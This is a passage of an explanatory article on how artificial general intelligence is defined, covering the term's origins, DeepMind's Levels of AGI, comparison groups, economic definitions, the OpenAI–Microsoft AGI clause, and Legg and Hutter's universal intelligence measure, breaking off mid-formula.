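# Artificial General Intelligence as Human-Level Cognition: How It Is Defined and What Form It Might Take

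## Where the term came from and what it is meant to pick out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds typical human abilities across the full range of cognition: perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning, learning, using language, and dealing with other people. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), such a system could also transfer skills between domains and take on novel problems without being reprogrammed for each one.

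AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs well on one kind of task but cannot carry that skill to others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. Programs for medical diagnosis or driving have the same limit, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* points out. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can draft a letter, translate it into Portuguese and write the code to email it to a list of customers. That makes it far more general than Deep Blue, though people still dispute how general, and how good, a system must be to count as AGI.

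The term is still disputed. Fortune (2026) called it "stubbornly amorphous", even though companies together worth more than $1 trillion say they are racing toward AGI. Some computer scientists avoid the term because they think AGI can't be measured, and others suspect that companies like it for that very reason. Part of the trouble is that two groups coined the term independently, for different purposes.

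### How the name arose

Researchers hoped to build artificial general intelligence before it had that name. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would within twenty years do any work a man can do, according to an older encyclopedia entry, *Artificial general intelligence*. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted a machine with general abilities (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). Neither prediction came true on time. During the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose programs, partly because the general problem had proved so hard, according to AI researcher Pei Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007).

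The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and that machines able to replace them would remove that limit. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the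 brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, quotes this definition in its history of the term but omits the words "industrial or military". Without them, the definition reads like a neutral description of a capable mind, whereas Gubrud was describing replacement labour for factories and armies.

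The second origin is a book title. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so". Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the name "lacked a certain pizazz" but was the best option available.

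The editors decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing, because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General intelligence" had the advantage of being familiar from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind those scores *g*.

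The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gave researchers their first working definition of the term. It loosely defined AGI as systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created.

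Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition covers a different set of machines from Gubrud's 1997 one. A program that could take over any post in a factory or a general staff, but had no understanding of itself and did nothing until someone gave it an order, would have counted for Gubrud but probably not for Goertzel and Pennachin. Gubrud's definition requires a machine to be able to do a person's work, while the 2007 definition does not mention people. A program that directs itself and slowly learns to handle one unfamiliar problem after another, but never gets as good as a competent employee at any of them, therefore has a fair claim under the 2007 definition and none under the 1997 one.

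That was deliberate. Workshops on "Human-Level Intelligence" were becoming common at the time, and Goertzel and Pennachin argued in the same preface that the phrase was a poor guide. Humans are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so it is hard to see what "human level" could mean for a machine built very differently. Their opening chapter goes further and describes human intelligence as "not all that general". For instance, most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation.

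Later definitions of AGI used the human comparison anyway. Legg himself later defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly every cognitive task that people can ordinarily do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who quotes the remark, calls it a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. OpenAI's definition also compares machines with people, but on economically valuable work rather than cognitive tasks. The objection from 2007 still applies, because anyone who defines AGI by human ability has to specify which humans and which tasks.

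In 2006, Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland. About forty researchers came. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many of them had been hiding their interest because they feared for their reputations. According to Wang, they agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, but did not agree on what AGI was.

### Generality and performance

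Much confusion about AGI comes from failing to distinguish how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, but it is narrow because it can do almost nothing else. GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, was fairly general because it would attempt summaries, translations and short stories, though it did most of them badly.

In 2023 Google DeepMind published a framework, Levels of AGI, that treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions. Performance is the "depth" of a system's capabilities, meaning how it compares with humans on a given task. Generality is their "breadth", meaning "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The framework classifies AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program,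 as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which is the second-highest performance level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the general systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI".

Performance and generality are separate dimensions but not independent, because the definition of generality includes a performance threshold. If *p(t)* is the percentage of people whom a system outperforms on task *t*, then the system's generality at threshold *θ* is the number of tasks for which *p(t)* ≥ *θ*. For example, a hypothetical system might outperform 20 percent of adults on ninety tasks and 95 percent of them on ten more. Its generality would be one hundred tasks at a threshold of 20, but only ten at a threshold of 50. Calling a system "general" therefore means little unless the speaker also says how well it has to perform.

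*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a different criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the DeepMind framework has only two categories for breadth, narrow and general. They propose five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Goertzel also thinks of generality as a matter of degree, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

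Another question is whether to count what a system can do now or what it could learn to do. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel wrote that by "general" they meant the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". By that definition, a bright child who has never seen a balance sheet would qualify despite failing an accounting test. The definition is weaker than the ability to solve every problem, which critics have sometimes taken "general" to mean but no AGI researcher has proposed.

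### Language models, benchmarks, agents and harnesses

Most arguments about AGI in the 2020s concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next fragment from the ones before. To produce an answer, the model generates a fragment, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. Because the training text covers nearly everything people write about, one model can handle law, cookery and computer code. On its own, though, it only takes in a prompt and returns an output.

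Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level math word problems, and HumanEval of short programming exercises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that people commonly take scores across a battery of such tests as evidence for or against general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet objected to this practice in 2019. He argued that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, whether or not the system can reason about anything unfamiliar. His concern with unfamiliar problems is close to what Goertzel and Pennachin had in mind when they asked for systems that learn to solve new problems. His argument also implies that a high score is much better evidence when the system has not already met the questions, or near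 copies of them, in training.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by surrounding it with a harness, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated turns. For example, if the job is to repair a faulty program, the harness sends the model a description of the fault and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. The model then proposes a change, and the harness makes it, runs the program's tests and feeds back any failures. The loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

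The parts of a harness can be as ordinary as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. One speaker on a World Science Festival panel listed these and argued that most recent progress had come from such additions rather than from making models bigger. Whether or not the speaker is right, harnesses complicate measurement. The same model may fail a task with one harness and complete it with another, so it is unclear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But people will use the whole system, and testing the model alone would reveal little about how that system performs.

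### The Turing test

The best-known test for machine intelligence, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is older than any of these terms. A human judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person, without seeing either, and decides which is which. If the judge is wrong often enough, the machine passes. Turing was arguing with people who thought intelligent machines were impossible, and the test let him set aside what goes on inside a machine and consider only its behavior.

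Turing recognized that a machine might fail his test even though it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it did was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built to pass. Goertzel and Pennachin likewise called the test sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence in 2007. They wrote that it seems unreasonable to expect a program without a body to talk convincingly about having the flu. People would do no better at imitating machines, since they cannot imitate even a pocket calculator without long delays.

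The claim that passing the Turing test is sufficient has since come to look doubtful. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33 percent of judges that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, which made its ignorance easier to excuse. In a 2024 study reported by Wikipedia, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen got a figure of 73 percent for its successor, GPT-4.5. These results show real skill at imitation, but a judge who can only exchange typed messages for a few minutes cannot see whether the machine can learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, find its way around a building or finish a long project. The result also depends on how shrewd the judge is. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson instead suggested an "employment test", which measures what fraction of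 the jobs people ordinarily do can be done acceptably by machines.

Nilsson's proposal judges whether a machine meets the human bar by testing it on work instead of conversation, but someone still has to choose the jobs and decide what counts as acceptable. The disagreement over claims in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived stems from choices like these.

A machine that matched human beings on every test of cognition could still take any of several forms. Gubrud pictured a replacement for workers and soldiers. Goertzel and Pennachin pictured a program that runs itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Other writers have imagined an oracle that only answers questions, a tool whose user makes every decision, or something closer to a market or a bureaucracy, through which people deal with one another.

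## Which people a machine must match, and at what

Definitions of AGI that sound alike often differ in whom they compare the machine with, what share of those people it must outperform, and on how many tasks. A machine can therefore meet one definition but not another.

### The comparison group

The most literal reading of "typical human" is the median adult, the one in the middle when all adults are ranked by how well they do a task. This standard works well for things nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation or planning a week's meals, but badly for specialized skills. The median adult cannot read a chest X-ray, draft a shipping contract or speak Estonian, so a machine that could do none of these would match the median adult on all three.

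Shane Legg's definition avoids this difficulty by counting only the tasks that people can ordinarily do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, keeps the specialized tasks but ranks a machine only against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a machine's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

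The choice of group changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose that a fraction *s* of adults have a skill, and that all of them do the task better than anyone without it. Suppose also that a machine outperforms everyone outside the skilled group and a fraction *q* of the people in it. The machine then outperforms a fraction *p* of all adults, where

*p* = (1 − *s*) + *sq*.

A machine can outperform 99 percent of adults at a task and still be so bad at it that no client would use it, if few adults can do the task at all. For example, if 1 percent of adults can draft a contract, a machine that drafts worse than all of them but better than everyone else outperforms 99 percent of adults. A machine as good as the median drafter outperforms 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 99.5 percent.

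Other researchers define the group by education. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma, because real situations call for knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling. Participants do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks test ten broad faculties, such as memory and attention, rather than trades. Nearly everyone has some of each faculty, so rare skills are mostly not a problem. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead chose a "well-educated adult", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. That is presumably a harder standard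 to meet, though the phrase doesn't specify how much harder.

Even the median is a demanding standard when a machine must reach it on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the sample median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Such scores tend to rise and fall together, however. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. Under the same assumptions, a machine exactly at the median on every faculty would equal or beat only one person in eleven on all ten.

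Some definitions compare the machine with the best humans. One in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Sarma and colleagues describe a similar bar, used by the forecasters Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, that requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to match the top scorer in their sample, but the uncertainty around the top score is hard to estimate. The top score also depends on how many people take the test, so researchers could raise the bar just by recruiting more people. The best of 100 people chosen at random will on average be at about the 99th percentile of the population, and the best of 10,000 at about the 99.99th.

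The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Large firms design airliners that nobody could design alone, so a machine could surpass every individual and still fall short of what people achieve together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this combined capability would be difficult, if not impossible, to measure.

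### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues set out their levels in a grid, with a row for each level of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the grid date from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
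|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
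| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be "artificial superintelligence" |

To earn a rating in the general column, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were only Emerging, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high. They also expect it to be below 100 percent, because individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven.

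The grid compares machines with unskilled humans at Level 1, skilled adults at Levels 2 to 4, and everyone at Level 5. The typical adult lacks rare skills, so a machine that only matched typical adults at reading contracts and X-rays would be at Level 1 for those tasks. Morris and colleagues nevertheless place Legg's definition at Level 2, which makes sense only because Legg leaves out rare skills.

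"Levels of AGI" is inconsistent about which people it compares machines with. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert, which should mean better than 90 percent of skilled adults, because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people cannot draw well, so this does not show how DALL-E 2 compared with illustrators.

No human being would qualify as a Competent general intelligence. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whose work Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, sees human generality in the everyday flexibility that lets people hold a conversation, run a household, bring up children and find their way around a neighborhood, rather than in the feats of chess grandmasters. But each person is skilled at only a few of the things that people do for a living. Nobody has ever been as good as an average radiologist, lawyer, structural engineer and Estonian translator, and so on through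 most cognitive work. A machine as good as a skilled person at everything would have a range of skills that only whole societies have had until now.

Whether the standard is too high depends on why someone wants to know. An employer who wonders whether machines could replace specialists needs to compare them with specialists. Someone who wonders whether a machine is intelligent in the way people are would learn more by comparing it with ordinary adults, who cope with most of life without expertise.

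Anyone making the comparison must also decide whether the people in it may use tools. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. In many offices in 2026, the realistic alternative to an AI system working alone is a person who uses AI, who is harder to beat than a person working without tools.

### Work as the measure

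Economic definitions compare machines with people at their jobs. Nils Nilsson's employment test, from 2005, counts the jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample jobs include receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner and housekeeping cleaner, so a machine would need a body to do them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) called the test even more demanding than Ben Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enroll at a university, take classes and earn a degree. One advantage of Nilsson's standard is that employers already judge whether people do their jobs acceptably. But employers judge differently, and some may tolerate mistakes from a cheap machine that would get a person fired.

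Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term with two quite different meanings. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, applied it to machines that could work in most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Here, as elsewhere, "typical human" is ambiguous, since the typical surgeon operates much better than the typical person. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a stricter definition, which requires machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without human help. They told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

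The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers of 1,714 researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. The corresponding date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The 69-year gap is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because people must also put the machines to work. However, an earlier survey led by Katja Grace, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), described the automation of occupations in terms of machines that "could be built", so that question was also about capability. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation".

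Until machines can do everything, counting the tasks they can do gives a different result from counting the jobs they can replace. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another expert survey, gives the example of AI that can do half of a lawyer's usual tasks without replacing the lawyer. Such a system would score 50 percent for that profession on a count of tasks and zero on a count of jobs.

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues credit this definition with focusing on what a system does rather than how it works, and with offering a possible measure in money. But it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues take it to be closest to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile,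 though a machine that outperformed the median worker could also fit the wording. *Fortune* (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which is a lower standard because it leaves out physical work and only requires AI to match humans.

A definition based on economic value leaves out much of what people use their minds for. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have no clear price. Parents earn nothing for looking after their own children, though a nursery charges for the same work. Also, if machines start doing a task very cheaply, its market value falls, and work that machines cannot do makes up a larger share of "economically valuable work". The definition then becomes harder to meet as machines improve, unless it fixes the prices of a particular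 year.

Morris and colleagues also object that a machine produces economic value only when people use it, which law or custom may prevent. They would count a system as AGI once it could do the work. Sarma and colleagues likewise distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once.

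Cognitive definitions avoid these problems with prices and adoption, but meeting one is weaker evidence that a machine could hold down a job. In an essay for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that people who design tests for humans assume that the test taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday, so the examiners don't need to check, but a machine might pass without being able to do that. Davis also points out that new technology often changes a process instead of doing exactly what people did, so a machine's score against humans may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

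### One machine under several yardsticks

The table below shows how a hypothetical machine performs on five tasks. The percentages for all adults come from the formula given earlier, and the last column shows each kind of work's share of the total pay for all five.

| Task | Adults who have the skill | Skilled adults it outperforms | All adults it outperforms | Share of pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
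| Summarizing a news article | 80% | 90% | 92% | 5% |
| Drafting a contract | 1% | 40% | 99.4% | 25% |
| Diagnosing an illness from written notes | 1% | 70% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Writing a computer program | 2% | 95% | 99.9% | 30% |
| Learning an unfamiliar office job in two weeks | 100% | 30% | 30% | 15% |

The machine is far above the median adult on four tasks and well below on the fifth. It qualifies as AGI if the term means beating the median adult at most things, but not if it means beating them at everything. Burnell and colleagues would count the fifth result as a significant cognitive weakness, because learning is one of their ten faculties.

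Compared with skilled adults, the machine is above the median on only three of the five tasks. That is well short of the very high share that Morris and colleagues expect to require, so it would remain an Emerging AGI. It reaches the 90th percentile on two tasks and the 99th on none. It also doesn't meet Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, which would require it to outdo human workers at all five.

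OpenAI's charter could give the opposite result. The three tasks on which the machine beats the median skilled adult account for 60 percent of pay, so it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if "humans" means average practitioners, but not if it means the best ones. Whether the machine passes Nilsson's test depends on how employers regard slow learning. Law firms, hospitals and software companies all expect newcomers to pick up local procedures, and they might turn down a machine that learned these more slowly than most people, even if it programmed very well.

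### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed afterward. At first, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI. The resulting system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", as VentureBeat reported in 2023. OpenAI could thus end Microsoft's rights to its most valuable technology by declaring that technology AGI, even though the term's meaning was disputed. According to Fortune, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly worried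 that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a more concrete test. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it doesn't measure how much of people's work a system can do. A system no more general than a search engine might earn $100 billion, and competition from equally good systems might keep profits low for one that could do any job.

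OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. Other provisions still depended on AGI. Until AGI, Microsoft's license would be exclusive, and only its cloud service, Azure, could offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

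In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but in April they removed the link between AGI and their contract. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September 2026 that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks from The New Stack in which he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Because the new terms rely on fixed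 dates and a cap, the two companies can work out what they owe each other without agreeing on what AGI is.

### Choosing a yardstick as a value judgment

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can define AGI without deciding what is valuable. They describe intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another example, because calling someone healthy describes the state of their body and also approves of it. On this view, choosing which tasks count as intelligent partly means choosing which human activities matter. OpenAI's definition gives more importance to work that the market rewards. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. Comparing machines with individuals encourages developers to build rivals to a single person rather than try to reproduce what groups do well.

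A machine's percentile depends on the test scores of the people it is compared with. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that critics have called such tests of human intelligence racist and ableist, partly because teachers' expectations affect some groups' results and because the tests ignore how disabled people perform in a broader social setting. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose also leaves out adults who did not finish secondary school, even though many of them raise families, run businesses and speak several languages.

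Morris and colleagues present their levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that one scale may not suit all these purposes. Someone assessing whether a system could help make a weapon cares much more about a few dangerous skills than about its performance on most tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn that a common measure becomes hard to replace once institutions have organized their work around it, as happened with university rankings.

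The main reply is that stating a standard is better than leaving it unstated. Morris and colleagues argue that shared definitions would give policymakers clear criteria and let people compare systems. Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point and say they did not attempt a definitive account of cognition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They do not regard value judgments as a flaw in a definition, and they think making those judgments explicit often leads to better decisions.

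The reply is convincing, within limits. Because Burnell and colleagues specify their sample, a critic can recruit a different one, give it the same tasks and see whether the machine's ranking changes. Nobody can test a bare claim that a machine is "human-level" this way. Leaving the term vague also causes practical problems. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI.

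Publishing a standard, however, gives other people little say in choosing it. Google DeepMind produced both the Levels of AGI and the framework of Burnell and colleagues, and it also builds systems that such tests would rank. Burnell and colleagues want independent auditors to check the tasks and the results. That would help catch bad tests and inflated scores, but an auditor who checks a score against secondary-school graduates has no reason to ask whether they were the right comparison group. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a wider public to take part in that decision, including people whom AI is more likely to harm.

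## Which environments and tasks count

After choosing which people to compare a machine with, researchers must choose what to test them all on. One test is not enough, however hard it is. Alexander (2019) proved this in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* for any environment that always responds the same way to the same actions. An environment is whatever a system acts on and receives observations from, including the goals set for it there. Suppose someone records a brilliant agent's actions in an environment with such fixed responses, then builds a second agent that plays back the recording. The second agent earns the same score while ignoring everything it observes.

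An examiner can keep the recording from passing by drawing new questions at random, but such an exam amounts to many exams. Varying the tasks also exposes inflexible systems. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. A test of general intelligence therefore needs a range of environments, and someone has to decide which ones to include and how much each should count.

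### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to settle both questions mathematically, without referring to people. They began with an informal definition, by which an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. They then made each part precise.

In their model, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds, and an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess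 to two. The rewards show the agent what its goal is, much as treats do for a dog, so the agent doesn't need to understand instructions.

Legg and Hutter next turn the stream of rewards into one score. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after round 640 the second agent stays ahead. Which agent did better depends on how much early rewards matter, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable setting for that. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own time preference built in. The score *V*(*π*, *μ*) is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*.

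Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer could simulate, even those with random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. If simple environments count for more, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

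The complexity of an environment, *K*(*μ*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This quantity is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives the agent's universal intelligence:

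Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all the environments.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program scores higher by keeping a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, since most environments contain some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

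No computer can run AIXI or calculate *K* in general, so Υ is a definition rather than a usable test. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by testing agents in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also takes running time into account.

Besides keeping the sum finite, the weights make it possible for some ways of learning to be better on average than others. If every environment counted equally, then for each one in which a habit helped there would be another in which it did equal harm, and all ways of learning would do equally well on average. Mathematicians call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, and some critics have argued that they make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their definition doesn't use. They are right, but an agent's rank therefore depends on the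 weights as well as on the agent.

Weighting by simplicity is also less neutral than it seems, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, but each bit of change doubles or halves a weight. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained.

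### Weighting environments by how much they matter to people

Ben Goertzel's alternative makes the choice of weights explicit. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialized for particular environments and goals. He called it pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

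Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *τ*(*g*, *μ*, |*T*|) *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*).

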